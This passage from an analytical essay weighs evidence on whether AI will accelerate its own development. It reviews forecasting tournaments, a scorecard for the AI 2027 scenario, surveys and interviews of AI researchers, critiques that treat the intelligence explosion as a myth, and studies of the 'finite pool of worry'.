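Specialists and superforecasters both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The specialists may have been closer because they expect a lot of progress in their own field, which helps when progress is fast, rather than because they understand AI better. On climate technology, specialists also expected more progress than superforecasters did, and they were less accurate as a result. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50.

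The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individual forecasters in both were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute also found correlations close to zero between the accuracy of people's short-run forecasts and their views about long-run risks. In this tournament, then, people who feared an AI catastrophe forecast about as well as those who didn't. The finding is only loosely relevant to Good's argument, because few of the questions were about AI and people can fear a catastrophe without expecting an explosion.

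The institute's newer panel surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. This result is compatible with a 60 percent chance by 2040, but the forecast can't have left much probability for the first year.

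In late 2025 the panel answered questions based on the idea that AI could set off an intelligence explosion by improving AI. One question was about the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 percent by the time the institute published the forecasts. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so luck may partly explain the surprising result.

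The wording of such surveys can mislead. The institute first reported a 23 percent probability of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030, but the question had asked experts to guess what share of the panel would later say that this scenario best matched reality. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) noted that the institute reworded the result after readers objected.

### What forecasters expect acceleration to do

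In a small study that addressed the dispute about an intelligence explosion more directly, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The study measured progress in effective compute, which combines more computing power with better algorithms. If a company uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

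The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. The organisers then asked participants to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The medians became 20.5 and 18 percent, so most of the disagreement disappeared. Supposing that AI had beaten people on day-long research tasks made little difference, since many participants already expected that by 2027.

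Participants also estimated the chance of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18 percent for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. When the organisers asked them to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates, but the gap remained. Most experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could match people at nearly everything, and they expected such AI to transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided on whether a threefold acceleration implied such AI, and they doubted that it would transform energy use because they expected physical obstacles and human intervention to hinder the change.

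If these participants are typical, measurements such as METR's later estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic will lead people to agree more about whether AI research is accelerating, but they will still disagree widely about whether that is dangerous. The participants may not be typical, since only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. METR also warns that some of the medians are fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

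### The AI 2027 scorecard

The best-known detailed forecast of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project. In a shorter scenario he wrote in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he foresaw export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

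Many of the steps up to late 2026 can now be compared with events.

| In the scenario | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company earns $18 billion a year | Late 2025 | Slightly early: about $20 billion |
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software | Mid-2025 | Late: 74.5% then, 81% at the end of the year |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | Late: October 2025 |
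| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | Wrong: 0 to 2 months among American companies |
| Best Chinese company is about six months behind | Mid-2026 | Roughly right: four months on one index, probably more |
| China begins to merge its AI projects under state control | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Leading company can keep out major criminal hackers | Mid-2026 | Not achieved by August 2026 |
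| Stock market rises 30% in 2026 | Late 2026 | Far short by early December |
| AI makes overall AI progress about 1.7 times as fast | Spring 2027 | About five months early, if METR is right |
| China steals OpenBrain's best model | February 2027 | Not yet due |
| AI outperforms the best human programmers, at low cost | March 2027 | Not yet due |

The stock market entry is based on the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares. Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* that the index stood at 24,187 on December 4, 2026. That is about 4 percent higher than at the end of 2025.

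The scenario's claims about jobs, such as turmoil in the market for junior software engineers by late 2026, are harder to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people with at most a year's experience made up 7 percent of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in late 2025, compared with 15 percent in 2019 and 2023. The drop fits the scenario, but some panel members blamed the wider economy.

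Several of the clearest forecasting errors concern what investors, governments and security teams would do. The authors say their biggest error was overestimating how much public attention to AI would rise, as measured by the survey they had chosen. This supports Lazar's complaint that forecasters study the technology and neglect how people respond to it.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. That figure averages by category first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. If each prediction counts equally, the mean is 75 percent and the median 84. The group had also published a faulty graph of the length of tasks AI could complete. Progress was 66 percent of the predicted pace when measured against that graph, and 104 percent when measured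 against the model the graph was supposed to show. People grading their own work have room to choose in such cases, though the group disclosed the alternatives and settled on a less flattering number.

By August 2026 they had raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent.

### How the authors changed their minds

During 2025 the scenario's authors came to expect slower progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had studied their models and predicted slower progress than they had, notes that they moved towards its view and then "snapped back" in early 2026. FutureSearch had also found the scenario far-fetched, but a year later it conceded that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed close to reality.

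AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he became somewhat more confident, observing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that three extrapolations had independently given nearly the same answer. The extrapolations used company revenue, the length of tasks AI can complete and how much AI speeds up programmers. The update acknowledges that the forecasters might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already thought.

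Less than three months later, METR's report overturned these forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. In August he had put even odds on there being a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, meaning an AI that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose. All the authors now expected one in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

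They supported the new dates with several extrapolations, most of which pointed to 2027 and one to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods use the same METR estimate or reports by Anthropic's own staff. The August methods had also agreed with one another. When something happens that a model had assigned a 4 percent chance, that is a reason to doubt the model as well as to bring the dates forward. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

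Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent. He also thinks people should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies themselves were describing their internal pace. If he is right, the jump in November came more from forecasters catching up on old evidence than from new evidence.

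### Errors in both directions

Others who take an intelligence explosion seriously have predicted progress that was too fast on some questions and too slow on others. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) revisited arguments he had found fairly compelling for very fast progress in 2025. They had suggested that by August AI might succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours, but it could not. The length of task that AI could manage was doubling about every 135 days, compared with a historical average of about 210, so progress was perhaps 50 percent faster than before, without a large jump.

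*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029. A two-year scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum finds AI revenue well below the roughly $100 billion a year he sketched, but does not judge his main claims because their predicted dates have not arrived.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that was meant to track something like the worldview of AI 2027. Respondents overestimated the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025, expecting 88 percent when it was 81 percent. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

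The broadest comparison comes from the writer Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that human-level AI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Todd had also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months.

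On this evidence, people who took an intelligence explosion seriously anticipated recent progress better than generalists did. But the forecasting questions were not independent. Fast progress in language models raised mathematics scores, coding scores and revenue together, so forty correct answers may reflect little more than one correct judgement that progress would be fast. The same expectation would have produced bad forecasts in the 1970s. Nobody can yet tell how much of the advantage came from understanding feedback in AI research and how much from being optimistic at the right time.

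### What AI researchers believe

Interviews are better than tournaments at finding out why people disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at them, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

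Twenty of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason was that it would amplify every other risk, followed by the concern that laws, institutions and human understanding could not keep up. Only two interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. Yet 16 of the interviews also included technical doubts about explosive growth, most often that computing power would run short.

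Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles, such as the difficulty of telling a groundbreaking idea from a mediocre one. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one company researcher thought change would be gradual and visible.

People at the companies said their leaders encouraged discussion of recursive self-improvement, while a doctoral student said that raising it in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers attributed their confidence to what they had seen, including past objections to AI progress that proved false. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress, and several people at the companies acknowledged that believers tend to leave universities to join them. First-hand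 knowledge, financial interest and selection would all make company researchers more confident, so we can't tell from the split alone which side is better informed.

Self-selection also makes the headline number uncertain. The proportion among everyone invited could be anywhere from 11 percent, if none of the 157 people who weren't interviewed shared the concern, to 97 percent, if all of them did. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. They asked for people who might disagree, but colleagues who recommend one another often share assumptions. One author developed the categories alone, and the team used Anthropic's Claude to sort participants' positions. The study is good evidence of the reasons researchers give, but not of how common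 each view is.

A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, avoids some of these problems. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some respondents about a version of Good's argument, in which AI does nearly all research and the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Roughly half of those asked gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct, a similar share to that in the first edition of the survey in 2016.

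Opinion in the field is thus divided, and neither camp is a fringe. But the survey predates almost all the measurements from inside AI companies, and its other results show that such opinions are unstable. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked instead about machines being able to fully automate every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from the previous year's survey.

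### Foreseeing fast progress and foreseeing an explosion

Nearly every forecasting question resolved so far concerned how capable or valuable AI would be by some date. A forecaster who expected fast but steady growth could have given the same answers as one who expected an intelligence explosion, so a good record on these questions doesn't show that the second forecaster was right that AI would speed up its own development.

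Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, applies this distinction to the news from Anthropic. He had helped to build the models that gave somewhat better than even odds of acceleration, and he took METR's report as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence for an explosion afterwards. He divides the feedback into three stages:

1. More capable AI provides more research labour. The report persuaded him that this effect is much stronger than he had believed.
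2. More labour increases the total research effort. A doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would block any large gain. It does not rule out a shortage that becomes serious later.
3. More effort produces more capable AI. The report raised his estimate here only a little, if AI labour caused most of the acceleration.

The explosion needs all three to remain strong with a fixed supply of chips, and Anthropic's supply was growing.

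*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes building a superhuman AI researcher from the further step of building an AI that surpasses experts at almost everything. The AI Futures Project's model treats that step as one more stage of AI research. Many people with longer timelines disagree, because AI may need data from medicine, business or other fields that AI research cannot supply. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, so its report gives those people no reason to change their minds.

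## Studies of the literature and the charge of myth-making

Some critics call the intelligence explosion a myth, and support the charge by examining what people write and say about it rather than by disputing particular forecasts. El Louadi, one of these critics, argues that the idea of an existential risk from AI works mainly as "an ideological distraction" from the power of large technology companies, and that a speculative financial bubble has inflated the idea. Some of his factual claims have held up better than others.

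The charge of myth-making combines claims about evidence, motives and effects. If the bubble burst, investors would learn that they had paid too much for AI companies, but not whether AI speeds up AI research. The charge is easier to assess as five separate claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| The story has a religious form | A close match with apocalyptic texts that accepted warnings lack | Believers may find it satisfying for reasons unrelated to evidence |
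| Its terms are vague | Papers that use "superintelligence" without any way to recognise it | Nobody can test the claim until someone defines the terms |
| It spreads because it is dramatic | Worry that rises without new evidence | People may worry too much, or may have worried too little before |
| It serves those who tell it | Private statements that contradict public ones | Their word alone counts for less |
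| It hides human choices | Forecasts that leave out laws, money and chips | The forecast may be wrong |

If forecasts leave out human choices, that is a direct reason to expect the future to differ from them. Vague terms are a reason to suspend judgement. If a belief resembles a religious one, follows a dramatic plot or is promoted by someone with a stake in it, that is evidence about the people who hold it, but they may still be right.

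### Vague terms and precise numbers

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, looking for unstated assumptions. On September 27, 2024, they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that mentioned AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, or that mentioned uncontrollable or rogue AI. The search produced 233 results. They removed 45 duplicates, then 78 papers after reading the abstracts and 29 more during the full reading. At least two of the three researchers read each remaining paper, using a shared list of questions.

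They found that a considerable share of the papers defined dangerous AI by inner states such as consciousness, self-awareness or moral feeling. One predicted that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its "own mortality". Papers that brought in such states quickly switched from AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. These papers tended to assume machine consciousness without explaining how it would arise.

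This is a weakness in those papers, but Good's argument, as Chalmers pointed out, doesn't depend on machines being conscious. Other papers in the sample define dangerous AI by ability. The philosopher Leonard Dung, for example, asks whether a system surpasses people in strategically important fields such as planning, persuasion and hacking. Bareis and colleagues criticise this too, as an engineer's view of intelligence. That criticism is too harsh, because an evaluator can test whether a system hacks better than people do, but not whether it fears its own death.

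Poor definitions also matter for safety. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that engineers can evaluate a system with specific uses, but that undefined systems such as AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They also criticize researchers for trying to make AGI safe without seriously asking whether anyone can or should build it. Many people who fear an intelligence explosion would agree, and would cite the impossibility of testing as one reason for their fear. Yudkowsky, whose outlook Gebru and Torres reject, called in *Time* in 2023 for the world to "shut it all down".

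Several analysts have replaced the vague terms with quantities that do not require a definition of AGI or superintelligence, such as Ord's generation time, Cunningham and colleagues' test for self-sustaining acceleration, and Anthropic's capability threshold. The charge of vagueness is therefore weaker against the claim that AI will speed up its own development. It is still strong against descriptions of where that process would end, because there is no agreed scale for abilities far beyond human ones.

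Critics also object when the literature is too precise. Bareis and colleagues found that estimates of dates and probabilities were very common in their sample, and argue that such figures make writers look like experts who can calculate the future. Loi and colleagues, of AlgorithmWatch, add that people learn the probability of heads from repeated coin tosses, whereas a probability of human-level AI by 2030 is only a personal judgement. Reassuring papers also use precise figures. One of Bareis and colleagues' own examples argues that AI agents built on language models could cut the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 percent.

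A personal judgement can still be useful if others can check it later. The Forecasting Research Institute could show how badly superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics only because the forecasters had given probabilities instead of just calling a gold medal "unlikely".

### What the papers and the search left out

Bareis and colleagues' most important finding is that almost no paper in the sample gave proper attention to the investment, chips, data centres or politics on which AI development depends. Most described AI as an independent agent whose abilities steadily grow. Thorstad was an exception, because he discussed the difficulty of making transistors ever smaller. Another was Leggett, who compared runaway AI with a market economy that already manipulates people to earn a return on capital.

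This omission is serious for an intelligence explosion because the mathematical models give very different results depending on whether the supply of chips grows. Bareis and colleagues suspect "strategic ignorance", meaning that writers ignore whatever would complicate the story. There are more innocent explanations, such as that a philosopher asking whether a superintelligent machine would obey people need not discuss the price of chips, although someone predicting that the machine will exist by a certain date should.

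The search also affected the findings. Its terms did not include "intelligence explosion", "singularity" or "superintelligence", so it would have missed a paper on feedback in AI research that never mentioned extinction or catastrophe. It also missed the blogs, books and institute reports where much of the debate takes place. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they say that critics seem to publish elsewhere, but many believers do too.

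The date of the search also mattered, because much of the later work deals directly with the conditions that Bareis and colleagues found missing. Davidson and Houlden's simulation covers chip supply, for example, and *AI 2027* covers politics and markets. The search took place about six months before *AI 2027* appeared and two years before METR's report on Anthropic.

### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

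In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci attributes the belief that computers will soon become transcendently intelligent, and that people will upload their minds into them, to Jewish and Christian expectations about the end of the world. He describes how the belief spread through *Rolling Stone*, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* and United States government reports. In an introduction for the journal *Zygon*, Geraci and Robinson explain that Geraci's earlier work compared the claims of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. He concluded that the modern writers had borrowed the structure of the ancient texts.

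The comparison to myth fits Moravec and Kurzweil, who promised a new world and an escape from the body. It fits Good's argument less well, because his three sentences don't mention uploaded minds or eternal life.

Geraci's claim about origins can at least be tested. If the belief comes from Jewish and Christian culture, it should be less common elsewhere, and he notes that different approaches to AI are common in Japan. But in the 2016 edition of Grace and colleagues' survey, researchers from Asia expected human-level AI decades sooner than those from North America. People evidently don't need a Christian background to expect powerful machines soon, though the hope of living forever inside one may be more specific to certain cultures.

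Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, lists six stages that stories of a coming transformation usually share: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a paradise. In the AI version, people suffer by losing their jobs, and the rescuer is the researcher who makes superintelligence share human values. Thelot infers from this resemblance that warnings about AI are "of less concern in the making of policy".

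A template this broad also fits dangers that everyone accepts. Thelot's own example of a rescue without a god is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, and asteroids do strike the Earth. No single group believes the whole AI version, either. Optimists believe in the prophecy and the paradise, while pessimists believe in the threat to survival. Many pessimists want nobody to build the machine at all, and they do not regard disaster as a necessary step towards paradise.

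Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. This is a better argument than the six stages because it records results. The list is a good reason to distrust anyone who announces a date without evidence, but it is weaker evidence about the overall danger, since no such list could ever include a correct prediction.

Another version of the religious charge is about the grounds for the belief rather than its plot. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, argued that neither pure reasoning nor observation supported belief in the singularity, and that believers were therefore fideists, people who believe on faith alone. In 2011 this was a fair criticism of anyone who felt certain. It was less fair to Chalmers, who had set out his premises and attached probabilities to his predictions.

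METR's measurements now provide some empirical evidence, at least for the claim that AI is speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project has also moved its predicted dates both earlier and later as results came in. Failed prophets have often changed their dates too, so a change does not by itself prove open-mindedness, but they usually moved them later.

The anthropologist Beth Singler is more interested in how such stories affect people today. In a passage that Bareis and colleagues quote, she writes that AI's expected advances already "affect our conceptions of ourselves now", depending on the stories that experts and others tell. Researchers can study this effect in people whether or not an explosion ever happens.

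### Worry caused by evidence and by storytelling

Agar and Vilaça explain the story's appeal without treating it as a religion. They borrow the word "charisma" from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for people whom others treat as having superhuman or exceptional powers. They argue that dangers can have charisma too, and that Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, has a lot of it. They compare this to wildlife conservation, where the Siberian tiger attracts far more concern than the endangered sandy blind mole-rat.

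They distinguish two causes of a change in how much people worry: an intrinsic cause is new evidence about the danger, and an extrinsic cause is anything else. The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus nearly wipes out humanity, led viewers to ask whether this could really happen. The series was an extrinsic cause because it contained no new evidence. No species in the real fungus's genus infects fish, amphibians or mammals. A scientific paper showing that a warmer climate had allowed these fungi to infect mice would be an intrinsic cause, and a good reason to worry more.

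Agar and Vilaça suggest that ChatGPT was an intrinsic cause for somewhat more worry about superintelligence, but that films account for part of the increase. METR's report on Anthropic was also an intrinsic cause by their definition. *AI 2027* is harder to classify because it combines a story with models and dated predictions, so the plot might worry one reader as much as the calculations worry another.

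They say openly that they do not estimate how dangerous superintelligence is, and they allow that it could be imminent. Yet they conclude that people tend to overestimate how much worry it deserves, which nobody can know without some estimate of how much it does deserve. Their argument shows only that storytelling can increase worry, perhaps from a level that was too low. They accept that this sometimes does good. *The Day After Tomorrow* dramatised climate change with an abrupt ice age that climate scientists do not take seriously, but it may still have brought public concern closer to the right level.

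There is also some reason to doubt that a dramatic story can spread a worry very far by itself. Skynet was already famous in 1991, but Agar and Vilaça themselves date the recent burst of speculation to the arrival of ChatGPT more than thirty years later. Public attention to AI has also risen less than *AI 2027* expected, even though its story was dramatic.

### Interests on both sides

AI companies have a financial reason to talk about superintelligence. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the promise to transform society as central to their sales pitch to investors. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) studies statements and documents from leaders in the field and argues that inflated promises have drawn unprecedented investment and political attention to something that lacks a clear definition.

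Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) disputes the writer Ted Chiang's treatment of the fear of superintelligence as a product of Silicon Valley. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, argues that the theory came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before technology billionaires did. Good's essays are even older. Alexander later helped to write *AI 2027*, so he has a side in the dispute, but his chronology is right. The companies can still exploit a fear that philosophers started.

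In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace much of the wish to build AGI to ideals rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, according to a summary by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to enhance human bodies and minds with technology, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the early eugenicists persist in the movement to build AGI.

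This kind of history may explain why some people want AGI and whose welfare they overlook, but it cannot show whether AI will accelerate AI research. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced correlation to statistics, and the method is valid regardless of his beliefs. The seven movements also include both supporters of faster AI development and people who want to stop it. Torres had once warned of the danger, and Bareis and colleagues quote one of those warnings, that AGI could be "a momentary flash" on the way to superintelligence.

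Dismissing the danger can also serve people's interests. Baum (2018), in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, drew on the history of the tobacco industry, which avoided regulation by promoting the idea that scientists had not settled whether smoking causes cancer. He defined politicised scepticism as public doubt intended to achieve something other than a better understanding of the subject. He took no position on whether superintelligence sceptics were right.

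Baum found no organised campaign in 2018 and thought that much of the scepticism was honest, but he saw hints of other motives. AI researchers had reason to play down grand predictions because disappointment had damaged them before. After the critical Lighthill report of 1973, a British research council sharply cut its support for the field. Mark Zuckerberg expressed doubts about superintelligence around the time Facebook was under pressure over fake news, which gave him a reason to present software as harmless. Baum acknowledges that this explanation may be conjecture. He also cites a survey of 45 projects to build AGI, only two of which dismissed concerns about its risks.

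It is hard to prove that believers are selling something or that sceptics are protecting something, because both accusations concern intentions, which public statements seldom reveal. The strongest cases rest on a conflict between what people knew privately and what they said publicly. Baum's example is ExxonMobil, whose scientists confirmed climate change while the company's publicity cast doubt on it. To show that an AI company had invented or suppressed fears of an intelligence explosion, a critic would need documents showing a similar conflict. Until then, it makes sense to discount the word of anyone who stands to gain. The same AI company may have reasons to exaggerate the prospect of an explosion to investors and play it down to regulators.

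### Choices that the story can hide

Loi and colleagues cite OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI" as an example of treating AGI as inevitable. Once listeners accept this, they discuss how to make AGI safe and no longer ask what kinds of AI they want, who should develop them and under what rules. They also pay less attention to slower dangers, such as human rights violations that weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against any great threat.

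Loi and colleagues' criticism of Altman's statement is fair. Their criticism fits MacAskill and Moorhouse less well, because much of the pair's work concerns treaties, laws and the danger that a small group will seize power, which Loi and colleagues mention only in a footnote. Their complaint that MacAskill and Moorhouse overlook the environmental harm of a race to build AGI is more justified.

Lifland and colleagues make their forecast conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development, which is more honest than calling the result inevitable. But a reader who wants to know what will happen also needs an estimate of how likely governments or companies are to slow it down.

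Milton Mueller, who has studied information technology policy for four decades, told Georgia Tech, his university, that computer scientists "often aren't good judges" of the social and political implications of technology. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts from the governance of digital technology. What *AI 2027* got wrong about governments and investors partly supports his view. But whether AI systems can improve AI software is mainly a question about computing, on which computer scientists' opinions deserve more weight.

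A story about humanity as a whole can also hide conflicts among people. Thelot asks who could afford to upload a mind or leave the planet. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, criticises the computer scientist Stuart Russell for assuming that all people have the same interests, when anyone trying to give AI human values has to decide whose values count. This is a good objection to some plans for a safe superintelligence, but it is no reason to think that a superintelligence is impossible, or that one built for a few people would be harmless to the rest.

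Critics have documented some of the story's influence on policy. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning to the European Parliament about the "risk of extinction from AI". Loi and colleagues report that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. The foundation's fellowship programme placed a fellow with US Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

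These facts establish access and money, but to show that the story distracted officials, critics would also have to estimate what those officials would otherwise have done. Bareis and colleagues wrongly say that the investor Marc Andreessen helped to move concern about existential risk to the centre of American policy. He is one of the best-known opponents of that concern. Loi and colleagues more accurately cite him as an example of technological optimism.

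### From texts to the world

Criticism of texts easily turns into criticism of people. Grba writes of "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality" and questions the psychological maturity of computer scientists. Even if he were right about all of them, Good's premises would be no stronger or weaker. He also says Bostrom does not explain how superintelligence would emerge, although Bostrom suggested several ways. Thorstad criticized those suggestions directly, which took more work than judging an author's psychology and gives believers an argument to answer.

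A careful reader can establish what writers claim, which terms they leave undefined and what they never mention. Bareis and colleagues do this for 81 papers, but they write of "many papers" and "a considerable proportion" without giving counts, so nobody can tell from the review whether machine sentience appears in twenty papers or in fifty. They also have no comparison group, and papers on nuclear fusion or geoengineering might ignore politics just as often. Bareis and colleagues have published their list of papers, so other researchers could do the counting.

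Their conclusion goes further than their method allows. They say that the futures in these papers are better described as speculative "wishful worries" than as plausible developments that policymakers must prioritize, though they say earlier that nobody can prove or disprove such futures. If all 81 papers were worthless, anyone who believed in the danger only because of them should believe in it less, but AI would go on improving AI research at the same rate.

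Their checklist for readers is more useful than their verdict. It covers whether a writer expects AI's abilities to grow linearly, exponentially or at a rate that depends on circumstances, whether the writer considers infrastructure, ownership and regulation, and what the writer stands to gain. Readers could ask the same questions about anyone who predicts that progress will soon stop.

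## Experiments on how warnings affect their audience

Agar and Vilaça fear that a vivid story about killer machines uses up worry that people need for other dangers. Researchers can test this by showing a warning to only some people and then comparing the two groups' views.

### What crowding out would look like

Crowding out is the loss of attention or resources for one problem because another has taken them. Testing whether warnings about extinction crowd out concern about present harms requires an estimate of what that concern would have been without the warnings. A fall in concern after a wave of warnings might have happened anyway, and a rise might have been larger without them. Suppose concern about biased algorithms goes from 6 to 7 on a ten-point scale during a year full of warnings. If it would have reached 8 without them, the warnings have reduced it by a point.

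Warnings might draw worry, attention or money away from present harms. People might worry just as much about those harms but read and talk about them less, or their views might stay the same while a foundation moves its money. Evidence against one of these effects is not evidence against the others.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks the public version of the claim into causal steps and questions each one. One step is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made people more afraid of extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, someone would still have to show that the investment drew effort away from present harms.

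### Worry and attention outside AI

The psychologist Elke Weber developed the finite pool of worry hypothesis in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. According to the hypothesis, people have a limited stock of concern, so a new worry displaces old ones. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews the evidence, which is mixed. For example, studies in Britain and the United States suggested that economic recession reduced concern about climate change, but later crises often did not reduce it.

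The COVID-19 pandemic was a severe test of whether a new worry displaces older ones, because it worried so many people so suddenly. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to respondents and their families, the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Yet the share of British tweets that mentioned climate fell by more than half.

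The drop on Facebook was even larger. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that links about climate change fell from 0.25 percent of all links Americans shared on a typical day before late March 2020 to 0.05 percent over the following months. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured both attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people became more worried about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The researchers concluded that attention may be finite, but they found little evidence that worry is. The study provides some of the best evidence against the finite pool of worry hypothesis, and Weber, the psychologist behind that hypothesis,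 was one of the researchers.

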